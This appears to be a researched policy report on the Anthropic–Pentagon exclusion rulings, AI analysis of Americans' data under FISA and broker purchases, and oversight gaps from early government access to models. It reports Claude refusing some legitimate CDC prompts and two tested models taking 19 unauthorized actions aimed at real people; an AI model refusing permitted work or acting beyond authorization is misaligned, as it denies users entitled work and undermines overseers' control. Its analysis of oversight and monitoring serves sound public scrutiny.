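The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under Section 4713 by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 192 F.4th 537 (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

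The majority held that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without intending harm. It read "manipulate" as "to operate or control skillfully" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". It therefore considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case.

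On that reading, the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic could secretly break into a deployed model. Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority found that its restrictions had stopped government users "on more than one occasion". A dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

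The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. It accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's argument that Anthropic had called for limits on AI for years without losing business, and that the Pentagon acted only after negotiations broke down. Katsas called the dispute essentially "contractual".

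Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that Congress meant the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert government systems, so it did not authorize the exclusion of Anthropic. She did not reach the First Amendment claim. At oral argument in May, she had said that "for the life of me" she did not see "any evidence of maliciousness", Law & Crime reported. The Clearinghouse summary reverses her view, describing her as arguing that Anthropic met the definition.

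Both readings have some support in the text. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", and someone can extract data without malice. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, and judges often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific ones before it.

Henderson's strongest point is that, under the majority's definition, a contractor able and willing to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. The same reasoning could apply to a safety filter, such as one of OpenAI's, that blocks a military request. The government would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. But courts that defer to the Pentagon as much as this one did may not examine those findings very closely.

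### Where the two rulings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between the statutes. One covers adversaries who subvert systems, while the other covers any person who manipulates them, so a company can fall under the second but not the first. Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and an order to private contractors. Both were much broader than the exclusion before the D.C. Circuit and harder to defend on military grounds.

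The rulings on notice are harder to reconcile. Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice in an urgent case, and Anthropic could respond afterwards. The social media orders from Hegseth and the President gave it no chance to respond. But both courts also considered the designations Hegseth signed in March, and they disagreed about whether the Constitution required a hearing first. The planned phase-out of up to six months weakens the argument that the Pentagon could not have waited a week or two for Anthropic's answer, although removing software from military networks safely takes time.

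The California and Washington rulings conflict most clearly over speech. The judges drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same events about why the government acted. They also applied different tests. In California, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove it would have acted the same way without that speech. In Washington, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion.

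The government's explanations are hard to reconcile. According to the D.C. Circuit, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company rejected an essential term. But government lawyers told Lin they also feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what its contract said. If that was the real danger, accepting the term on February 27 would not have removed it.

The two courts also gave different weight to the same incidents. The government cited Claude's refusal of some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 as a reason for concern. Lin noted that the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The evidence before her about the overseas operation was that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software supplier. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had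 no objection to that use.

Much of the remaining difference is over how far judges should trust the executive on national security. The D.C. Circuit spoke of giving "more deference" to the executive's national security assessments and asked whether the Pentagon had enough support for its conclusion. The case for that approach is that judges cannot run a war and may know little about the systems involved. Lin accepted that the government deserves deference, but she compared its claims with the evidence and with officials' conduct at the time. Her approach makes a court more likely to catch a pretext, but it could also lead a judge to overrule a precaution that military officials had good reason to take.

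### Rehearing and appeal

The rulings leave Anthropic excluded from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on them, but not from civilian agencies. GSA, which had suspended Anthropic's models in February, later expanded its government-wide agreement with the company.

Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, while Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind support the opposite conclusion. The court had not announced a decision on the petition by November 20. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published that day, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit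 reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and appeals courts grant few such petitions.

In California, the government appealed the March injunction on April 2, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The final judgment in August probably makes the appeal moot, because it replaced the temporary order. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a final judgment, and it is unclear whether it has done so. If the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, upholds Lin's findings on speech and the D.C. ruling stands, the Supreme Court would have more reason to take up the question.

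### What Anthropic could see and stop

The lawsuits produced unusually detailed evidence about how a supplier can enforce limits on a government customer. Anthropic has three kinds of protection in its commercial model, but they work differently in Claude Gov:

- **Training.** Anthropic trains its models to follow certain values and refuse some requests. This affects how a model behaves after delivery, but Anthropic cannot change the training of a deployed model.
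- **Monitoring.** The commercial product can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only assigns risk scores to prompts. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the system cannot block anything.
- **Contract.** The usage policy prohibits certain uses. For military work, Lin found that it was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technically, and that the company had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude.

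Suppose an analyst broke the usage policy by using Claude Gov to search purchased location data for patterns in the movements of thousands of Americans. The system might give the prompts high risk scores, but Anthropic would receive neither the prompts nor the scores. It would probably learn of the breach only if a government employee or contractor told it, and classification rules might make that disclosure a crime. Even then, Anthropic could not switch the model off, though it could complain, go to court, or refuse to supply the next version.

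Someone inside the government would have a better chance of finding the misuse. If the agency kept the risk scores, an inspector general could request them, choose the most worrying prompts, and ask the analyst what they were for. Anthropic's monitoring system may therefore be more useful to other overseers than to Anthropic.

Training is the only one of these protections that works without human monitoring, but it is imprecise. A model receives the request and any attached files, and often cannot tell whether a court has approved a search or whether a person will check a target. It may refuse legitimate work, as happened at the CDC, or help with a prohibited task that a user has divided into harmless-looking steps. The D.C. Circuit treated trained-in refusals as part of the national security risk. Lin's finding that the usage policy was purely contractual is consistent with this, because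 a model may refuse some requests even though its maker cannot enforce the contract.

OpenAI's screening software and cleared staff may show it more than Anthropic could see, but the staff still depend on the Pentagon for access.

Anthropic's most effective power was refusing the terms, which made the dispute public, led senators to ask questions, and forced the government to defend its position under oath and in court. But the Pentagon still got what it wanted through the agreement OpenAI published the day after Hegseth's deadline and the May agreements that followed.

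Refusing was also risky. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. The government cited reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, though by then Lin had suspended most of the restrictions. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might not have survived long enough to win in court.

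### Who should set the limits

The government's case rests on the same principle as NSPM-11, that officials accountable to voters should direct the military. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, makes the argument more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if the supplier of an essential tool reserves control over lawful uses.

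Some of that uncertainty comes from the limits themselves, because a term such as "mass surveillance" can be interpreted in different ways. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to request an exception. The company presumably meant to offer flexibility, but phoning a supplier during an operation is a poor way to decide whether a weapon may fire. Pentagon lawyers and commanders also have classified information about the mission that Anthropic does not.

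There is also a practical reason to use supply-chain law. Much of the Pentagon's access to Claude came through other companies' products, so canceling Anthropic's own contract would not have ended that access, and officials needed a way to reach those contractors. However, the Justice Department acknowledged that even without the Section 3252 designation, the Pentagon could tell contractors not to use Claude, which suggests a milder measure was available.

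Anthropic argues that a seller may decline uses it considers unsafe or wrong, and that the buyer can then go elsewhere. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He described the limits as a judgment about "how these particular models behave", which the maker may understand better than the customer. A maker can offer that judgment without taking over military decisions.

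This analogy works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. The surveillance limit was partly a judgment about what the government should be allowed to do, since the law might permit collection that Anthropic would forbid. The company's defenders answer that existing law did not anticipate AI, and that people who build a technology may refuse to help with legal uses they consider wrong. Until Congress acts, a contractual limit may protect people from surveillance that the law allows.

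Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, from groups that included retired military officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties organizations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Only Thayer's brief supported the government. The number of briefs doesn't show that Anthropic was right, and the technology companies have an interest in preserving their own contract terms. But the support of former service secretaries and senior national security officials suggests that opposition to the designation extended beyond people who distrust the military.

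The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, and Thayer accepts that a company may refuse to sell. They disagree about whether a supplier may sell for some purposes but not others, and about what the government may do to a company that insists on such limits. Ending a contract costs the company that business, but labeling the company a national security risk can also drive away other customers, which gives the government a way to discourage suppliers from asking for limits.

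The D.C. Circuit decided that the Pentagon could exclude a supplier that withheld permission for uses such as letting a model select and attack targets without human approval, or analyze large collections of data about Americans. Neither court decided whether any particular military use of Claude, including these, was lawful.

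## AI analysis of Americans' data and the surveillance courts

Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance mattered because federal agencies already hold a great deal of information about Americans that they obtained without individual warrants. They buy some of it from companies and collect some of it while spying on foreigners. The law controls how agencies obtain this data and, to a lesser extent, how they search it, but it has far fewer rules about what they may infer from it.

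### Data that agencies buy

Data brokers gather personal information from phone apps, websites, credit bureaus and public records, combine it into profiles, and sell access. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a filing in support of Anthropic, lists the military, the FBI, the Internal Revenue Service and the Department of Homeland Security among the buyers. Special Operations Command bought a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it, and trace where else one of them has been. The NSA and other parts of the Pentagon have bought internet traffic records that can reveal which websites a person visits.

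In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of someone's location history. The Court extended that reasoning to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). Agencies maintain that neither ruling applies when a broker sells the data willingly, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. A 2024 intelligence policy calls for extra protection of sensitive purchased data, but each agency decides which data is sensitive and which protections to use.

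The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the location data it buys on Americans in a separate database, and staff need internal approval to search it. That is a safeguard, but no judge is involved. The Pentagon's technology chief says the law and department policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans, but the department does not count buying this data as surveillance. Defenders of the purchases point out that private companies and foreign governments can buy much of the same data.

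### Communications collected under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress passed in 2008, let agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a court order for each target. Intelligence officials estimate there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If an American engineer emails a supplier in Turkey who is a target, the NSA may collect her email. Officials call this incidental collection and have never published an estimate of how many Americans it affects.

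Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but surveillance under it continues. The FISA Court had approved another year of collection in March, and a transition rule keeps existing orders in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. Companies must still comply until then. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end date as March 17, 2027, and reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing to renew the law before January. As of late November, Congress had not decided whether to renew it.

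The government says that more than 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. Without it, agencies would generally need a separate court order, based on probable cause, for each target they monitor through American companies. In June, two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. A program under such an order could operate without the yearly review by judges that Section 702 requires.

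### Why analysis has fewer rules

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches and seizures, so judges have concentrated on how the government gets information. CSIS's *Section 702* argues that officials need no warrant to read what they already lawfully hold, just as the FBI can use tax returns that the Internal Revenue Service has on file. The FISA Court has repeatedly agreed. But a federal trial court in New York held that searching such data with an American's name or other identifier requires a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The ruling covers the search but not the conclusions an analyst draws from the results.

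Focusing on collection and searches made practical sense when only people could read the material. An agency might hold billions of messages, but its analysts could read only a small share, so limits on search terms also limited what the government learned.

Before searching Section 702 data, an analyst must have a foreign intelligence purpose, choose terms that are not too broad, and record a justification. FBI staff also need approval from a supervisor or a lawyer to search for an American. Agencies must eventually delete much of the data that nobody has found useful, and their reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1".

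Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, describes how a language model could weaken each of these safeguards:

- **Searches.** A model matches meaning as well as words, so it can find an American without anyone entering her name or email address.
- **Deletion.** If a model reads everything and marks much of it as potentially useful, less of it will reach the five-year deletion deadline.
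- **Masking.** A model may work out who "USP1" is from details in several reports, without the formal request that an analyst would have to make.

An analyst might ask a model which of the Turkish supplier's contacts could obtain restricted aircraft parts. The question has a foreign intelligence purpose and names no American, but the answer may be the engineer. If the analyst typed her name instead, the stricter rules on searches for Americans would apply. The existing rules would still forbid questions with no foreign intelligence purpose, such as who is organizing a protest. They work less well when the answer to a legitimate question exposes someone the analyst did not ask about.

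A 2023 change to the NSA's rules may leave more room for AI analysis of Americans' data. The agency excluded "processing" from its definition of a search, and the FISA Court approved. Processing includes any automated step that identifies, labels or organizes messages without showing them to a person or using them for intelligence analysis. In 2024 the court approved a CIA system that automatically mines data on arrival but returns results only when an analyst searches. The court reasoned that data nobody has retrieved does little harm, and that automatic sorting can protect privacy by reducing how much people read.

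*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, largely defends this reasoning. The government has redacted the technical details, but the note infers that the systems are probably similar to search engines built on language models. Under the court's approach, a model could label the engineer's email "access to aircraft parts" before anyone had a reason to look for her. The search rules would apply once an analyst retrieved the email, but by then the model would already have done most of what it takes to find her.

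### What it costs to read everything

An agency that spent two hours reading the records of each of one million people would need two million hours, or 1,000 analyst-years at 2,000 hours a year. No agency could do this quietly with human staff, because it would need funding, office space and a thousand analysts who all kept the work secret.

The comparison below uses OpenAI's August 2025 launch list price for GPT-5, which was $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written. It assumes that an analyst costs $150,000 a year, including overheads, and reads 250 words a minute. It also assumes that 30,000 words make about 40,000 tokens and that the model writes an 800-token summary of each person.

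| | Analysts | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2 million hours | 40 billion tokens, or $50,000 |
| Writing | Included in the hours | 800 million tokens, or $8,000 |
| Total | $150 million | $58,000 |

The model costs about six cents a person at commercial prices. A classified network would add the cost of secure computers and of preparing the data, but even if the model cost 20 times as much, the total would be less than 1% of the cost of the analysts.

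Checking the results would cost much more. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the people, reviewing those 10,000 cases at two hours each would take ten analyst-years and cost $1.5 million. An agency under pressure might skip that work. It would also have trouble measuring the error rate. As Patel points out, if a model flags someone as a threat and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something else prevented the attack.

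### What the FISA Court reviews

Congress created the FISA Court in 1978, according to CNN's *Spy Court Fast Facts* (2026). When the government wants to monitor a particular person inside the United States, a judge examines the evidence against that person. Law360 quotes Judge James Boasberg, a former presiding judge of the court, as saying that he usually just signs the surveillance order without writing an opinion, so there is little to publish.

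Under Section 702, the court instead reviews once a year the categories of intelligence that officials want and the procedures for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching the data. It doesn't approve the 349,823 individual targets. It also has no role in purchases of commercial data or in most overseas spying under Executive Order 12333. If a model combined the engineer's email with location data bought from a broker, the court would have reviewed only the rules for the email.

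The judges can appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government, but they learn of most violations from the Justice Department. They sometimes reject the government's procedures. Lawfare recounts that in 2018 the court found the FBI's search procedures unlawful because they did not require the FBI to keep proper records of searches for Americans or give adequate reasons for them.

The court's ruling of March 17, 2026, may be the closest thing to a new rule on AI searches. The court renewed Section 702 collection but objected to tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use to process messages, The American Prospect (2026) reported, citing the *New York Times*. Daily Caller News Foundation, also citing the *Times*, reported that the ruling bars agencies from filtering search results to examine the communications of particular people in contact with foreigners. If that is right,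 the court may treat narrowing a set of results as another search, which would also affect a chatbot that answers follow-up questions. But it is unclear from the public accounts whether the tools use AI.

The latest ruling on how agencies search the data is still classified while Congress debates whether to revive Section 702. According to government documents, officials review such opinions for release within 180 days, a period that ended on September 13. *Senators* (2026), a VPNLab.io news summary, reports that Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff called the continued secrecy illegal and asked for an explanation by November 6.

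### Standing and state secrets

Someone who suspects that an agency has misused her data can sue in an ordinary court, but she first has to show that the agency has it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), people who regularly spoke to likely targets abroad challenged Section 702. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a future injury must be "certainly impending" to give plaintiffs standing. It found that these plaintiffs relied on a chain of guesses: that the government would target their contacts, use Section 702 to do it, get the surveillance court's approval, succeed, and pick up the plaintiffs' own conversations. They had also spent money on travel to avoid using the phone, but the Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm.

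AI analysis would leave the engineer with more to guess at. Even if she could prove that the NSA had her email, she might also have to show that a model had analyzed it and that someone had acted on the result.

The state secrets privilege can block even a plaintiff who has evidence. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), three Muslim men in California alleged that the FBI had sent an informant into their mosques to record people because of their religion. FISA lets judges examine some surveillance evidence in private, and the men argued that this procedure replaced the privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the government could still invoke the privilege, but it did not decide whether the men's case had to be dismissed.

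The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, faced both barriers when it sued the NSA. The first was standing, but in 2017 an appeals court let the suit proceed because the foundation communicates with so many people around the world. In 2021 the same court ended the case on state secrets grounds.

Criminal defendants have a better chance, because prosecutors must notify them when they use evidence derived from Section 702. Such a notice led to the New York court's ruling on searches. But many uses of AI would never lead to a prosecution. If a model's mistake put the engineer on a watchlist or led to her being questioned further at the border, she might receive no notice.

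### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was designed to deal with some of these problems. It is an independent agency with up to five members, who have security clearances and can examine counterterrorism programs without having to prove that the programs harmed them. It can't stop a program, but it can publish what it finds. In 2014 it concluded that the NSA's phone-records program lacked a sound legal basis and had never made a concrete difference in a counterterrorism investigation. In 2023 a majority of its members recommended requiring the FISA Court's approval for most searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans.

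President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025, which left one member. The board needs three for a quorum. Without a quorum, it cannot open new reviews or issue official reports, though staff can continue some existing work. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put that decision on hold. The board had therefore lost its quorum before the Pentagon announced its agreements to put frontier models on classified networks. With a quorum, it could have examined the use of those models on Americans' data, at least for counterterrorism.

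### How long two secret programs lasted

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without court orders. The agency also began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including the numbers and times but not what people said. The two programs are the best available test of how quickly outsiders find and stop secret surveillance.

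| | Warrantless wiretapping | Bulk phone records |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2001 | October 2001; under FISA Court orders from May 2006 |
| Disclosure | December 2005, in the *New York Times* | June 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden |
| Ruling | August 2006, by a trial judge | May 2015, by an appeals court |
| Start to disclosure | 4 years 2 months | 11 years 8 months |
| Disclosure to ruling | 8 months | 1 year 11 months |

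In both cases, secrecy accounts for about six-sevenths of the delay. Courts moved fairly quickly once the public knew, and a trial judge ruled provisionally against the phone-records program as early as December 2013. Whether plaintiffs could sue also depended on what had leaked. An appeals court threw out the wiretapping ruling in 2007 because the plaintiffs could not show that the NSA had intercepted their own calls. The phone-records plaintiffs had standing because Snowden had leaked an order to a phone company that served them.

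Court approval did not make the phone-records program lawful. FISA Court judges renewed it repeatedly from 2006, but none wrote an opinion explaining its full legal basis until August 2013, after the program leaked. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

An AI program could be even harder to discover than the phone-records program, which required orders to companies, where lawyers and engineers knew about the orders. An agency that runs a model on data it already holds needs no new order and perhaps only a few analysts. Even the model's supplier may not know about the program.

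### What internal compliance catches

Intelligence officials reply that the system has changed a lot since 2001, and that their own lawyers and auditors now find and report mistakes. A 2024 law put many of the FBI's internal controls into statute. *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy*, a government fact sheet, lists prior approval and written reasons for searches about Americans, training, and reports to Congress when the FBI searches for a member of Congress. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports Section 702, says the law contains more than 50 reforms.

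FBI searches of Section 702 data for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* and Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). Much of what the public knows about earlier abuses, including improper searches for protesters and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, comes from violations the government reported to the FISA Court.

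But those totals are incomplete. In August 2024, Justice Department reviewers discovered that the FBI had a filtering tool whose searches nobody counted or audited, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). They told the court, and the department shut the tool down in early 2025. That was much faster than with the two earlier programs, which outsiders took years to learn about. But nobody could check the searches later, because the FBI had not recorded the reasons for them.

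The FBI then reportedly used a similar tool, this time with the Justice Department's apparent approval, until the court objected in March 2026. Internal reviewers can catch employees who break the rules as the department understands them, but they are less likely to notice when the department has misinterpreted the rules, so someone outside the department may have to catch that.

Outsiders can sometimes check the reviewers' work by requesting records, since requesters need not prove that an agency spied on them. Eddington (2026) reported that on March 18, 2026, Boasberg ordered the Justice Department to give the Cato Institute records of Section 702 violations. The same approach could work for AI if agencies keep each question, the messages the model used and the names it returned. If they log only the search terms that analysts type, an auditor would see a question about aircraft parts but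 could not tell that it had led to the engineer.

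## Failure scenarios if an agency gains capabilities its overseers lack

An auditor may be unable to judge an AI search, even with its complete log, if the agency used a model that nobody outside the executive branch can run. No public evidence shows that a US agency has such an advantage over its overseers. But a confidential White House process now offers the government early access to some new models. Some researchers argue that a large enough lead could let a few officials escape oversight altogether.

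### How a gap could open

An agency could most directly gain capabilities its overseers lack through early access to models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets up a voluntary way for companies to give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order does not limit how long those partners may have a model before its public release, so an agency could have it much more than a month before the public does.

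An agency may also get a version with fewer restrictions. Claude Gov came with a looser usage policy than the commercial product, and government testers sometimes turn safety filters off. The UK's AI Security Institute did so in July 2026 when it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The two models took 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations. Executive Order 14409 does not specify whether US agencies will get models with their filters on or off. If the filters are off, an auditor who tries to repeat an agency's work with the public product may only get a refusal.

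Computing power could widen the gap between an agency and its overseers even if both had the same model. In NSPM-11, its June memorandum on national security AI, the White House told officials to plan for more computing power by September 3, including high-security AI computing centers and a test range. With enough computers, an agency can run thousands of copies of a model at once. A congressional committee with a few commercial subscriptions could not repeat a job that took those copies a month.

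### What the confidential process covers

On August 4, White House staff took AI companies through the finished early-access framework. Nolan reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, though one source said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). A White House official told Politico the administration was engaging with "many more" companies than those three.

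The White House does not plan to publish the framework and will share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders have to rely on the executive order and on reporting based on unnamed sources, mainly Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

| Subject | Executive order | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
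| Models covered | Those whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
| Who decides | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials | Various officials carry out the review, not a single agency |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for release |
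| Security | Rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | The government and the developer choose them together | Names not public; unclear whether foreign governments qualify |
| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Nolan takes the limits on employees to mean that a company's staff may lose some access to its model during the review. If so, a few officials could briefly have better access to it than most of the engineers who built it.

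The NSA's role is awkward because it evaluates models and is also one of the agencies with the most use for a model that is good at hacking. Companies may decline to submit a model, but they cannot opt out of the agency's classified benchmarking, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out. The NSA's director then decides which models count as covered. The order calls for rules on how the government may use the models it receives, but those rules are in the unpublished framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA may use a model in its own operations during the 30 days or only test it.

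The process is also less voluntary than it looks. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had to turn both models off worldwide, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office. Trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the department lifted the controls on June 30. A company that saw this happen to a competitor may not feel free to refuse a review. By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

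Even so, the review may miss important models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers don't participate, if the government defines covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

### What Congress knows

The executive order does not require any report to Congress. On August 3, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials to ask who decides that a model is dangerous, under what legal authority, and how a company can appeal. They also asked how the administration records the changes it tells companies to make to their models, so that the Federal Records Act and the Freedom of Information Act still apply. One of the five was Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque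 Oversight*, 2026). That position makes him one of the eight congressional leaders whom the President must tell about even the most sensitive covert actions. If he had to ask such basic questions in a public letter, most members of Congress probably knew very little.

In October the AI framework was still secret, and two Democratic senators were asking how much influence the industry had had on it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). They wanted an answer within 30 days. It is unclear whether any committee has read the framework in closed session.

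Some of the pressure comes from the right. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for the framework's release in September. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models can do.

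Secrecy has some justification. Foreign intelligence services might use a published threshold to identify which models are worth stealing, and developers have trade secrets to protect. The Congressional Research Service notes that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems creates a target for attackers. These reasons are much weaker for basic rules, such as who reviews a model and whether agencies may use it before its release.

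In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to expand independent testing of advanced models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* lists a federal AI standards center, the Energy Department and its national laboratories, and qualified outside groups among the testers. The federal testers would know much more than Congress does now, but they also answer to the President.

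### How long a lead might last

Anyone can download an open model and run it privately, so an inspector general could use one to examine classified records without sending them to a supplier. Nolan describes the open models from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as uncomfortably close to the American frontier.

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. For hacking, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Both figures count from a closed model's public release. An agency with a month's early access could therefore be at least four months ahead of an overseer who uses an open model, and seven or eight months ahead in hacking.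 If the company never released the model, the lead could be longer.

An agency can make major changes to a program in a few months, often before an audit could be finished. DOGE canceled more than 1,400 grants within about three weeks of first meeting with the leaders of the National Endowment for the Humanities. Overseers also need to know which data the agency used and what its staff asked, which they cannot learn just from having a comparable model.

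### Errors repeated at scale

The four failures that follow are scenarios, in rising order of severity. Smaller versions of some have already happened.

Suppose a benefits agency uses a new model to decide 500,000 claims, and the model misreads one unusual type of medical form. If the form appears in one claim in 200, the mistake affects 2,500 people. The model is likely to make the same mistake almost every time, whereas caseworkers tend to make different mistakes, and some would ask a colleague about the form.

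AI failures have already happened with weaker models, including the one DOGE used to value contracts at Veterans Affairs. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a failure inside a military workflow "can propagate quickly", and the consequences there could be worse than a misvalued contract.

Suppose a model mishandles claims that include a particular form, and 0.5% of claims include it. An auditor who checked 300 random claims would have about a 78% chance of finding at least one with the form (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰), but she would also have to recognize the mistake. If the model usually reads medical files better than she does, she may assume it noticed something she missed. Appeals would give a clearer warning, especially if many successful ones involved the same form or began just after the agency switched to a new version of the model.

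### Lawful use that nobody can review

Imagine that an intelligence agency uses an unreleased model to read several million documents and recommend 12 foreign organizations for closer surveillance. The agency has legal authority to watch all 12. A committee hears about the program in a closed briefing, but its staff cannot run the model or read the documents, so they cannot tell whether the recommendations were sound.

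Legislatures and courts have long supervised agencies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, explains that legislatures and courts often check an agency's procedure when they cannot judge its conclusion. Judges ask whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons rather than ones it made up later. Judge McMahon could rule on the humanities grants without knowing how ChatGPT works because she had the prompts, the spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

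Caputo suggests requiring AI systems to give reasons too. That would help, but a capable model can write a plausible explanation for almost any decision, and the explanation may not describe how the model reached that decision. A committee would learn more from the model's results on cases where people know the right answer.

Overseers may not have a right to a supplier's test results. Lawfare notes that many of the Pentagon's AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules, so their safeguards depend on what the Pentagon and the supplier negotiate. Such a contract might not require the supplier to hand over tests or logs.

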